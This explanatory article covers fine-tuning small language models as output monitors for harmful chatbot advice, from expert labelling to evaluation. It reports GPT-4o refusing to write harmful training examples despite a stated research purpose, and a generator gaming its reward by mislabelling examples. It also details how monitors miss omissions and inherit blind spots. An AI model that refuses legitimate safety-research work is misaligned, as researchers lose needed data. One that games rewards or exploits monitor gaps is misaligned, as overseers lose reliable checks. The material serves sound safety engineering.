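# Fine-tuned small language models as monitors for harmful chatbot advice

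## What an output monitor does and how it is scored

An output monitor is a second model that reads a chatbot's reply before the user does and decides whether the user may see it. Operators use monitors to screen for many kinds of text, including weapons instructions, sexual content and harmful advice. Harmful advice is advice that departs from professional best practice in a way that could injure the person who follows it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20% of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

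Many operators also screen the user's request, but an input filter does not check the chatbot's reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, give the example of an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. This limitation is even greater for personal advice. For example, a question about chest pain when climbing stairs contains nothing worth blocking, and any harm will come from the reply.

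Luettgau and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for a trial at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), with co-authors from the London firm Limbic AI. In July 2025, the team had 2,302 UK adults talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then widely used by consumers. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the team asked them whether they had followed the advice and how they felt. Because many participants were seeking advice on real problems, the researchers wanted to shield them from harmful replies. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, to screen every GPT-4o reply. They also used its flags to estimate how often GPT-4o would have produced harmful advice without a monitor.

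### The path of one reply

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her tablets make her drowsy and asks what to do. An application without a monitor usually displays the answer as the chatbot generates it, but one with a monitor can hold the finished answer, send a copy to the monitor and display the answer if it passes.

If the monitor flags an answer, the application has to show the user something else. In the AISI trial, a flag made GPT-4o generate a new reply, and the participant never saw the first one. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a medical chatbot with a stricter rule that no reply may contain individualised medical advice. A "guardrail agent" screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break the rule, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. In Lenin and colleagues' design, the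 monitor only supplies a signal, and the application chooses whether to stop the reply, replace the rest of it or send it to review.

Buffering makes the user wait for the whole reply and then for the monitor. The alternative is to score the reply while it streams. HaloGuard 2.0 does this by estimating the probability of harm at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the application can cut the reply off partway. But the opening of a reply is often ambiguous. Lenin and colleagues point out that the first few words of an answer about making a chemical can lead into step-by-step instructions, a general account of the chemistry or a refusal. A streaming monitor can therefore stop a reply that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one only after the user has read the harmful part. Advice seems a poor fit for streaming monitors because the sentence that makes a suggestion safe ("but ring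 your pharmacist first") may come last.

### What the monitor reads and what it returns

A monitor can read the reply alone, the reply with the user's last message, or the whole conversation. The usual definition includes the user's message. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes response moderation as asking whether a response is unsafe given the prompt. A short reply can be hard to judge without that message. "Yes, you can double it" is harmless if the user asked about the flour in a recipe, but may be dangerous if they asked about a sleeping tablet.

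A monitor that sees the user's message may learn to judge the message and ignore the answer. Lenin and colleagues tested for this with matched pairs, each containing a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. The first version of their guard got only 13.9% of the pairs right. They blamed their training data, in which almost 98% of the unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone was usually enough to predict the label. Part of the remedy was a second round of training on 106,043 corrective replies, and they report 38% fewer false positives afterwards. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, but anyone with labelled data can run the matched-pair test.

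Each item in the AISI training data paired a user message with a piece of advice. Luettgau and colleagues do not specify whether the live monitor received only the reply or also the user's message and earlier turns. A builder needs to decide this early, because a model trained on pairs may behave differently when given only the reply.

What comes back can be as simple as a label. The AISI monitor ends in a classification head, a final layer that produces one number for each possible answer, here "harmful" and "not harmful". Writing those numbers as *z*<sub>h</sub> and *z*<sub>s</sub>, the standard conversion to a probability of harm is

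*p* = e<sup>*z*<sub>h</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>h</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>s</sub></sup>).

The application then flags the reply if *p* reaches a chosen threshold. Choosing the answer with the larger number is the same as using a threshold of 0.5.

Other monitors also name the categories of harm they find. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents one that adds a numeric risk score. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a compact model that produces a safety label, a harm category and a judgement on whether the reply is a refusal, all in one pass. Blocking a reply requires only the score, and the categories mainly help whoever reviews the flags later.

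### Why advice is harder to judge than banned content

Banned content isn't easy to detect either. A nurse may have good reason to ask about overdose thresholds, and Lenin and colleagues note that harmful and harmless replies on such subjects share a vocabulary. Still, the difference is usually in the text, for instance in how specific the instructions are, whereas the harmfulness of advice often depends on a fact outside the text.

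*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the words "stop taking your medication" as its example of near-certain harm, in scoring instructions for a judge that knows nothing about the user. That is a sensible default, but whether the advice is harmful depends on the patient. A doctor may say the same sentence to a patient whose drug is doing damage, while another patient on another drug could come to serious harm by stopping suddenly. A monitor that always flags the sentence will block some correct advice, and one that never flags it will let dangerous advice through. Training on the sentence alone cannot teach a monitor to separate the two cases.

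Kempermann and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They collected answers from three leading chatbots to questions about health and money, then had OpenAI's o3 model rate each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once without any facts about the user and once with a full profile. With the profile, the average for highly vulnerable users fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), although the answers were the same. The team then added up to five personal facts to the question so that the chatbot could take them into account. The ratings for vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the ratings o3 gave without the profile. No panel of experts checked o3's ratings, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

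Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same pattern in real use. They collected ChatGPT histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used a Google model to score 5,657 health conversations with and without what the user had revealed in earlier ones. Of the conversations scored low-risk on their own, 25.8% were scored high-risk when the model was given the history. In one of them, ChatGPT recommended heavy compound exercises for muscle toning to a user who had had surgery on the small intestine. The conversation scored 6 out of 7 without that history and 1 with it. Changes in the other direction were rarer. Depending on the country, between 5.6% and 9.9% of the conversations scored high-risk on their own were scored low-risk with the history. Here too the scores come from a model and not from clinicians, and users with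 a recorded history already had riskier conversations than average. Even a much smaller effect would matter to a builder, though, because a monitor that reads one reply at a time cannot catch these cases.

A reply can also do harm through what it leaves out. One author closely read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found that 56 lacked a referral to a professional or played down the urgency of the problem. One reply to a user with chest pain on exertion listed only benign causes. Every statement in such a reply may be true, and it contains no forbidden phrase that a filter could match. The monitor therefore has to detect that something a competent professional would have added is missing.

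Detecting that a reply contains advice is much easier than judging whether the advice is harmful. *Backprompting* (2025) describes a detector for health advice in chatbot output and expressly leaves aside whether the advice is helpful or harmful. Such a detector can work for a product that must never give medical advice, but it would block most of the useful replies from a chatbot whose purpose is to advise.

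### Three ways to get a monitor

- Prompting a large model needs written instructions that define harm, and access to that model for every reply.
- Using a published guard model, which its makers have already trained to classify text against a general list of unsafe categories, needs a machine to run it and a list that covers the harm in question.
- Fine-tuning a small model (roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer) needs a set of advice with expert labels, and a training run.

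Prompting is the quickest to set up. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) includes a prompt in which the judge reads a patient's question and the reply, then rates the reply from 1 (an appropriate refusal) to 5 (clearly dangerous). The judge must look for unjustified confidence and a missing referral to emergency care, and must disregard length and tone. This is zero-shot prompting because the prompt contains no worked examples. The prompt for the medical chatbot's guardrail agent did include many examples, and its developers tuned it on dialogues that medical students had labelled, so prompting can require expert labels too. A large model's judgement of harm is also no substitute for a human one. *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found only low to moderate agreement between three large models and human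 raters. It tested offensive language, privacy invasion and similar harms, so the result is only a caution for monitoring advice.

Guard models have already been trained on data that someone else labelled. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes several, including Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the same model AISI started from. Llama Guard 3 answers "safe" or "unsafe" and names the categories that the text violates. The weakness of guard models is their list of categories. FlexGuard's range from violence and illegal behaviour to privacy, discrimination and misinformation, and a reply that persuades someone to resign without another job doesn't clearly fit any of them.

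Supervised fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples paired with the correct answer. It lets the builder define harm with examples from the domain where the chatbot will work. AISI used this method, and experts rated each piece of advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful).

### Scoring a monitor

To score a monitor, the builder runs it on replies whose correct labels are already known and counts four outcomes. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

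| | Monitor flags | Monitor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Safe replies | 120 | 680 | 800 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of all replies that are harmful before any monitoring: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful replies that the monitor flags: 180 of 200, or 90%. Papers also call it recall or sensitivity.
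- The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of safe replies that the monitor flags: 120 of 800, or 15%.
- Precision is the share of flagged replies that are harmful: 180 of 300, or 60%.
- Accuracy is the share of all replies that the monitor gets right: 180 plus 680 of 1,000, or 86%.

Accuracy is the simplest of these measures to quote, but it is also the easiest to misread, because a monitor that never flags anything would score 80% on the same replies without catching any harmful ones.

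Changing the threshold changes every measure except the base rate. Suppose the builder raises it, so that the monitor flags only the replies it scores as most likely to be harmful, and it now flags 120 harmful replies and 40 safe ones. The false alarm rate drops from 15% to 5%, precision rises from 60% to 75%, and accuracy rises from 86% to 88%. But the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, so 80 harmful replies reach users instead of 20. Someone who compared the two settings on accuracy alone would still choose the higher threshold.

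A low false alarm rate can also mislead. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that OpenAI's general moderation service, tested as an input filter for medical questions, raised almost no false alarms but blocked only 46% of the harmful queries.

Papers on guard models often report a single figure, F1, which combines precision and catch rate as 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate). The table gives an F1 of 0.72. F1 weights precision and catch rate equally, but they are seldom equally important for advice, where a missed harmful reply may injure someone and a false alarm may delay the reply by a few seconds while it is regenerated.

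A monitor can also use more than one threshold. HaloGuard 2.0 flags a streaming reply when one token's probability reaches 0.975, or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold lets it catch very short harmful answers, and the lower one catches replies that gradually become harmful.

Catch rate and false alarm rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so neither changes merely because harmful replies become rarer. Precision, however, falls sharply, which matters because harmful advice is far less common in live traffic than the 20% assumed here. All the measures also treat the labels as correct. If the experts rated a reply safe without knowing the patient, and it is dangerous for that patient, passing it still counts as correct and does not lower the catch rate.

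## Labelling harmful advice and fine-tuning a small model on it

A fine-tuned monitor learns what counts as harmful from its examples, so most of the work is writing and labelling them. Luettgau and colleagues describe AISI's process in a supplement to their paper. Pareto, the company that recruited the experts, describes some of the practical difficulties in its case study, *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety*.

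### Writing and grading the examples

Nine advisers, including doctors, therapists and coaches, helped AISI design a dataset in four domains: medical, mental health, careers and relationships. They split each domain into topics they expected people to ask for advice about. The 88 topics include job scams, grief, parenting and stopping prescribed medication. In focus groups, the advisers then wrote a grading rubric for each domain and drafted sample scenarios for every harm level from 0 to 4. The rubrics cover psychological as well as physical harm.

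The team had GPT-4 write the examples. Each one contains a user's message, a piece of advice, the intended harm level of the advice, and an explanation. The prompts asked for sincere questions from adults and avoided the phrasing people use to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Filters then removed vague, repetitive or off-topic examples, which left 6,707.

Examples at levels 3 and 4 were the hardest to get. Pareto reports that models like GPT-4o refused to write advice that could cause serious harm, even when the prompt explained the research. The team requested more examples than it needed, explained the purpose at greater length and tracked why the models refused. It eventually got enough harmful examples, but the models wrote them on request. Bad advice that a chatbot gives by accident may well be subtler, for instance leaving out a referral, and a monitor trained on blatant errors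 could miss it.

Two experts graded each example independently, giving at least 13,414 grades in total. They also marked whether the example was relevant to its domain. If their grades differed by more than one level, a third expert graded the example without seeing the first two grades.

### How closely the experts agreed

The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement they would reach by chance:

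κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items the graders agreed on and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share they would be expected to agree on by chance. Suppose two experts sort 100 replies into harmful and safe. Each calls half of them harmful, and they agree on 60. If both had labelled at random, they would have agreed on about 50 (25 harmful and 25 safe). Kappa is therefore (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.2. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On a widely used scale by Landis and Koch, values up to .20 count as slight agreement, .21 to .40 as fair and .41 to .60 as moderate.

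AISI's experts reached slight to fair agreement:

| Domain | Examples | Share of the 6,707 | Kappa | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 1,236 | 18% | .35 | 15.3% |
| Careers | 2,257 | 34% | .25 | 32.3% |
| Relationships | 1,661 | 25% | .23 | 37.7% |
| Mental health | 1,553 | 23% | .11 | 14.7% |

Luettgau and colleagues don't report raw agreement, but the kappa formula gives a rough estimate. If the experts used all five levels equally often, chance agreement would be 20%. A kappa of .35 would then mean that two medical experts gave the same level to 48% of examples, and a kappa of .11 would mean that two mental health experts did so for 29%.

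Basic kappa can make agreement look worse than it is because it counts a disagreement between levels 0 and 1 as much as one between 0 and 4. Weighted versions count small disagreements less than large ones. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two raters scored AI advice on three scales and reached weighted kappas of .76 to .91. They differed by more than one point on fewer than 3% of responses. The team had refined its rubric in a calibration phase before the main rating, which probably improved agreement.

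Kappa also drops when one answer is much more common than the others, because coders would then often agree by chance. The coders in *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) judged whether replies about mental health encouraged the user to see a professional. About three-quarters of the replies did. The coders agreed on 77% of them, yet a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa was only .39. *AROMA* (2026) reports a kappa of .33 despite raw agreement of 81%. For such lopsided data it recommends Gwet's AC1, which was .74. Lopsided data is unlikely to explain AISI's figures, since the team designed the dataset to cover all five levels.

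Other studies suggest that professionals often disagree about advice from chatbots. In *MATRI* (2026), three medical professionals rated whether answers to maternal health questions were correct, with a weighted kappa of 0.45. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses on eight factors with a shared rubric. Their reliability score was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and consistently so, because each had a different view of how much risk to tolerate and how directive a chatbot should be. The study concludes that neither averaging the ratings nor hiring more raters would settle such disagreements. Averaging "safe" and "harmful" can also produce a middle grade that neither expert would defend.

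Expert agreement isn't always low. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated simulated conversations on separate questions, such as whether the chatbot guided the user towards human care, and their agreement was about 0.77. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the higher agreement to the separate questions alone, but a builder could reasonably try several narrow questions before asking experts for one overall grade. The answers would also show which part of a reply the experts disagree about.

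### What the disagreement did to the labels

To deal with the disagreement, AISI first ignored the grades of any expert whose overall kappa was below .21. It then gave each example a final level, using a third expert's grade if there was one. Otherwise it used the rounded average of the two grades, or the one remaining grade if it had excluded the other grader. Finally, it removed examples whose grades had a variance of 1 or more. The paper reports 423 removals and a final dataset of 6,274 examples, although 6,707 minus 423 is 6,284.

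Dropping graders with low agreement makes the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. An expert who notices a drug interaction that colleagues miss will also have a low kappa. The rule probably affected mental health most, since average agreement there was below the cut-off. This may partly explain why mental health made up 23% of the original examples but only 14.7% of the training set. When kappa is as low as .11, it would be better to revise the rubric and grade a new sample than to continue with whichever graders happen to agree.

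Smaller decisions also affect the labels. Grades of 2 and 3 average 2.5. Rounding up puts the example among the harmful ones, but Python's default rounding takes halves to the nearest even number and gives level 2. The variance rule is also ambiguous. If two experts give grades of 0 and 2 and a third gives 1, dividing by the number of grades gives a variance of 0.67, and the example is kept. Dividing by the number of grades minus one, the default in many statistics programs, gives a variance of 1, and the example is dropped. That second formula would drop every example that needed a third expert. Luettgau and colleagues do not specify which formula they used.

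The filtering also made the test easier. AISI removed the disputed examples before setting aside a test set, so the test contains none of them. For the monitor it deployed, AISI also left out level 2, so in the test the model had to separate levels 0 and 1 from levels 3 and 4, on examples where the experts had roughly agreed.

This helps to explain why the fine-tuned model matched the final labels 96% of the time, even though the experts who produced them often disagreed with each other. Only about 6% of examples failed the variance test, which suggests that most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, and few of those cross the gap between 1 and 3. The score may also be high because GPT-4 wrote each example to a requested level of harm, so the model could have learned how GPT-4 writes when asked for dangerous advice. That would raise the score on a test set from the same source but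 be of little use on live replies, which GPT-4o wrote to help users. Testing the model on real replies graded by experts would show whether this happened.

### Training the classifier

Training starts with a template that turns each example into a single piece of text. It might put "Question:" before the user's message, "Advice:" before the reply and "Harmful or safe?" at the end. The live monitor has to use the same template, because even changing a heading can shift the scores.

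The builder also sets a maximum input length, and the software cuts off any text beyond it. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) trained one small guard model with a limit of 128 tokens. That may be enough for the user prompts it classified, but most chatbot advice is longer and would lose its ending, including any caveat there.

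The model then needs a way to answer. One method trains it to produce a single token, such as "harmful" or "safe", as the next word after the template. A language model already assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the builder can read a score from the two that matter:

*p* = P("harmful") / (P("harmful") + P("safe"))

If the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.62 and "safe" 0.30, with the remaining 0.08 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.62 / 0.92, or about 0.67. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a description of Meta's guard model, explains a similar method that uses the probability of the first output token as the "unsafe" score. AISI instead replaced the model's final layer with a classification head. A new head has to be trained from scratch, whereas the single-token method uses what the model has already learned about the words "harmful" and "safe". But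 a head can never return an unexpected word.

During training, the software compares the model's probabilities with the correct labels and calculates the cross-entropy loss:

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>n</sub> Σ<sub>c</sub> *y*<sub>n,c</sub> ln *p*<sub>n,c</sub>

*N* is the number of examples in the batch, and *p*<sub>n,c</sub> is the probability that the model gives to class *c* for example *n*. The term *y*<sub>n,c</sub> is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the loss for one example is the negative logarithm of the probability of its correct label. If a reply is harmful and the model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The software then works out how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss and moves on to the next batch.

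The formula also shows why wrong labels do so much damage. Suppose the model correctly gives a safe reply a 5% chance of being harmful, but an expert has mistakenly labelled it harmful. The loss is 3.00 instead of 0.05, so this one mistake adds as much to the average loss as almost 60 similar examples with correct labels.

Adjusting all 8 billion weights takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters avoid this by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the model uses

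*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

where *B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows, and α sets the strength of the addition. A matrix in Llama-3.1-8B with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million weights. With *r* set to 16, the adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. NVIDIA used this rank, with α at 32, to turn the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B into a guard model, and fitted adapters to the attention layers, the feed-forward layers and the output layer. Cruz Filho and colleagues' adapter for a model with 0.5 billion parameters has 8.8 million weights. Luettgau and colleagues do not mention adapters. They trained on eight of NVIDIA's H200 processors, which have ample memory for updating every weight in an 8-billion-parameter model.

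Fine-tuning also requires choosing the learning rate, batch size, maximum length and a few other settings. AISI used Optuna, a program that tries combinations of settings and uses the results to pick the next one. It allowed ten attempts per model, compared them on a validation set made up of 10% of the training data, and then trained each model once more with the best settings. Each run passed through the training data three times. The test set must stay out of this search, or the chosen settings will suit its examples and the final score will be too high.

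### Levels, balance and the test split

AISI first trained its models to predict all five levels. The models predicted the exact level for 67% to 70% of the test examples, and most of their errors were within two levels of the label. AISI then switched to two classes because the monitor only had to decide whether to block.

A five-level model can make that decision too, and it lets an operator change which levels to block without retraining. Suppose it gives a reply probabilities of 5%, 15%, 35%, 30% and 15% for levels 0 to 4. The chance of level 3 or 4 is 45%, and the chance of level 2 or above is 80%. An operator could start by blocking on the first figure and later switch to the second. The drawback is that cross-entropy ignores the order of the levels. If the correct level is 4, the loss depends only on the probability of level 4, so it is the same whether the remaining probability is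 on level 3 or level 0.

Level 2 is difficult to label. Counting it as harmful will block more acceptable advice, while counting it as safe will let more doubtful advice through. AISI removed level 2 examples from both training and testing, though the live monitor still had to judge such replies. Luettgau and colleagues write that it flagged advice above level 1, but their two-class model was not trained to put level 2 advice in either class.

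Leaving level 2 out of the test set can raise measured accuracy substantially. The five-level test set had 550 examples, and removing the 110 at level 2 left 440 for the two-class set. An accuracy of 96% on those 440 means about 18 errors. If the monitor flagged half of the level 2 examples, it would make 55 more errors whichever class the builder assigned them to, and accuracy over all 550 would be about 87%. A builder who leaves level 2 out of training should still keep it in the test set and report what share of it the monitor flags.

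The balance between classes matters as well. If 95% of the training examples are safe, a model can reach a low loss by calling nearly everything safe. Cruz Filho and colleagues corrected for rare categories by giving their positive examples extra weight in the loss:

*w* = min(12, √(*n*<sub>neg</sub> / *n*<sub>pos</sub>))

A category with 1,000 positive examples and 49,000 negative ones gets a weight of 7. When the team removed the weights from its smallest neural network, the share of harmful prompts it blocked fell from 49% to 26%. The false alarm rate also fell, from 16.7% to 9.0%, but only because the network flagged fewer prompts of every kind. No other component the team tested had a clear effect.

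AISI balanced the data, with equal numbers of examples at each harm level in the test set, so half of the two-class test examples were harmful. A model trained on such a mixture will usually overestimate the probability of harm in live traffic, where harmful advice is rare. The builder has to allow for this when setting the threshold.

The balancing may also have removed many of AISI's labelled examples. The test set of 550 is supposed to be 15% of the data, but 15% of 6,274 is 941. The table of domains lists 1,661 examples for relationships, which is too few to be 37.7% of a training set of more than 5,000. Both figures would make sense if the team had dropped examples from the more common levels until about 3,670 remained. This is only a guess, because the paper doesn't describe such a step. But the model may have been trained on closer to 3,000 examples than 6,000, which matters to anyone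 using AISI's numbers to plan a budget.

The last choice is how to divide the examples between training and testing. AISI split them at random, keeping the mix of topics similar in both sets. A test example about stopping medication was therefore probably similar to training examples that the same model had written from the same topic description. The test score measures how well the monitor handles new examples on familiar topics. To measure how well it handles unfamiliar topics, the builder has to keep whole topics out of training and test on those.

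Some of AISI's topics overlap, such as "in-law conflicts" and "navigating in-law relationships", so splitting by topic name would not be enough to separate the training and test prompts. A builder should merge overlapping topics before choosing which to hold out. Removing duplicates is a weaker precaution. Cruz Filho and colleagues standardised the text and then deleted every training prompt that matched a test prompt. Their software can also search for near-duplicates, but two differently worded questions about the same drug would pass both checks.

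Pareto says that AISI has released the model and the dataset on Hugging Face. Luettgau and colleagues report a single accuracy figure for the whole test set, but anyone with the data can measure accuracy in each domain or repeat the training with a split by topic.

### Synthetic data and labels from a larger model

Expert grades are expensive, so builders often look for cheaper data. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Apple trained a 300-million-parameter guard partly on text from other models. The team generated a million user queries, half safe and half unsafe, starting from public datasets and examples written by human testers. The guard judges queries, not replies, so the results are only a guide for monitoring chatbot advice.

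Adding more synthetic data did not reliably help. On ToxicChat, a public set of real messages to a chatbot, the guard's F1 was 0.49 with the original training data, 0.59 after the team added 100,000 synthetic queries and 0.55 after it added a million. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.77 when the team converted each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and kept only the synthetic queries close to real ones. Those real queries also came from ToxicChat, so part of the gain may be specific to that source. To filter data this way for an advice monitor, developers would need a sample of the chatbot's real replies, which AISI did not have when it built its dataset.

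Synthetic labels can also be wrong from the start, because the generator may not follow the prompt. Ilin and colleagues treat every such label as doubtful. Their remedies include having several large models vote on each example and looking for examples whose loss stays high throughout training, since those are often mislabelled. The second method needs care with advice, because borderline cases that divide experts will also have a high loss, and removing them takes out the examples most important for training the monitor.

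The team rewarded a generator for writing examples that were hard for the guard to classify. The generator began to produce unsafe text under the label "safe" and safe text under the label "unsafe". These examples earned the reward because their labels were hard to predict, but they were useless for training. After two rounds, F1 on ToxicChat had fallen from 0.69 to 0.47.

Another way to save money is distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce labels supplied by a larger one. Cruz Filho and colleagues published a full procedure in August 2026. They used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets, which took roughly eight hours on a graphics card with 8 GB of memory. They then trained several smaller models on these labels and tested them on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts. The test labels did not come from Llama Guard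 3, because otherwise the test would only have measured how well the small models copied it.

The small models copied Llama Guard 3 well. The 0.5-billion-parameter model blocked 70.8% of the harmful prompts and raised false alarms on 3.8% of the harmless ones, compared with 73.6% and 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. But harmful advice was among the weakest categories for both. Across the full test, the models caught only about 14% of the prompts in that category and usually labelled the rest safe.

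Cruz Filho and colleagues blame the category, because models of very different sizes all failed at it. Their broad definition includes specialised medical, legal and financial advice as well as harm that someone causes by advising others, and they argue that the text often doesn't look harmful on its own. The definition may well be part of the problem, but all the small models learned from Llama Guard 3, so they would have failed in the same way if it had mislabelled the training data. The team acknowledges elsewhere that the smaller models inherit the larger model's blind spots. AISI's result also counts against the idea that small models can't detect harmful advice, although its test was much easier in the ways described above. A builder who wants to monitor advice should check a guard model's labels before using them.

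Larger general-purpose models may do better, depending on the rubric. In the study of suicide risk, GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians' consensus at 0.81, slightly better than the clinicians agreed with each other. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model caught more than 91% of the counselling responses that two experts judged harmful, but its kappa with the experts was only 0.33 to 0.39. A model's agreement with experts on one kind of advice is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on another.

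A sensible compromise is to have experts grade a few hundred replies from each domain and compare a large model's labels with theirs. If the model's labels match the experts' about as well as the experts' labels match each other, the model can label the training set. The test set should keep its expert labels in either case.

Votes on internet forums are another possible source. In *AdvisorQA*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) ranked answers from a Reddit advice forum by their votes and took unsafe advice from a sister forum that allows only unsafe advice. Votes show which answers readers found helpful, but a professional might not consider those answers safe. A classifier trained on the two forums might also learn to tell them apart by their style.

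### Tracing a fault back to the training data

Many mistakes in labelling and training stay hidden until the monitor runs on real conversations. The symptoms often point to the cause.

| What the operator notices | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers reject most of the flags in one domain | The experts in that domain disagreed | Have new experts regrade a sample without seeing the labels |
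| Similar, mildly doubtful replies get opposite verdicts | Training left out level 2 | Count the level 2 examples that the monitor flags |
| The monitor catches blatant errors but misses omissions | A model wrote the harmful examples on request | Test on real replies that experts judged harmful |
| Performance drops on a new subject | Training and test sets shared topics | Retrain with whole topics held out |
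| The monitor flags far more replies than expected | The training data contained too much harmful advice | Score a sample of live replies |
| Long replies get odd scores | The software cuts off the end | Count the replies that exceed the maximum length |
| The monitor repeats a larger model's mistakes | The larger model supplied the labels | Compare both with expert grades |

Errors in the test labels are harder to spot because they distort the score itself. If a monitor's true accuracy is *a* and a share *e* of the test labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, the measured accuracy in a two-class test is

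*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a monitor with a true accuracy of 96% would score 91.4%, and a perfect one would score 95%. When the training and test labels contain the same mistakes, the measured accuracy is too high instead, because repeating those mistakes counts as correct. New labels from experts who took no part in the original labelling can reveal this, provided that they don't make the same mistakes.

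## Fine-tuned small models against prompted large ones

AISI tested three sizes of Llama before and after fine-tuning and compared them with GPT-4o. GPT-4o and the Llama models without fine-tuning worked zero-shot, so they had only written instructions to go on. Luettgau and colleagues report these accuracies on examples that the team had kept out of training:

| Model | Method | Classes | Test examples | Accuracy |
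|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 8B and 70B | Zero-shot | Safe or harmful | 440 | 71–77% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | Safe or harmful | 440 | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Fine-tuned | Safe or harmful | 440 | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | Safe or harmful | 440 | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Fine-tuned | Safe or harmful | 440 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned | Five harm levels | 550 | 70% |

This test used the 6 August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while the chatbot in the trial ran on an earlier version from May 2024.

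An earlier paper, *SLM as Guardian* (Kwon, Jeon and colleagues, 2024), reports that a small model detected harmful user queries at least as well as publicly available large models. AISI's test is more relevant to monitoring advice, because it covers chatbot replies and uses labels from experts.

### What fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning raised the 8B model's accuracy from 77% to 96%. With 440 examples, the margin of error on that gain is about 4 points, so chance can't explain it. Some of the gain may reflect a weak baseline, though. Llama-3.3-70B scored no more than 77% zero-shot, at least 16 points below GPT-4o, which is surprisingly low for its size.

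One possible reason is the answer format. The prompted models had to write their verdicts as text, so a rambling or badly formatted answer could count as a mistake. The fine-tuned models had a classification head that could only return one of the two classes. Luettgau and colleagues print the prompts for their other automated graders but not for this one. A better prompt might have brought the Llama models closer to GPT-4o.

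Once AISI had fine-tuned the models, size made almost no difference. The 70B model's one-point lead over the 8B model amounts to four or five examples. On the five harm levels, the 8B model scored 70% and the 70B model 67%, but chance could easily produce that gap too. Published guard models show a similar pattern. *DT-Guard* (2026) lists F1 scores on chatbot responses for three sizes of the Qwen3Guard model: 0.858 with 0.8 billion parameters, 0.853 with 4 billion and 0.863 with 8 billion. Size helped slightly more on user prompts, where F1 rose from 0.825 to 0.852.

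### Whether the three-point lead is real

On 440 examples, an accuracy of 96% means about 18 errors and 93% means about 31. The fine-tuned 8B model therefore beat GPT-4o by 13 examples. The standard error of the difference between two accuracies is

SE = √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*] = √[(0.96 × 0.04 + 0.93 × 0.07) / 440] ≈ 0.015

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3 points, to either side, so it runs from about 0 to 6 points. The lead is therefore on the conventional borderline of statistical significance. Rounding adds some doubt, since the published percentages are consistent with a lead of 10 to 16 examples.

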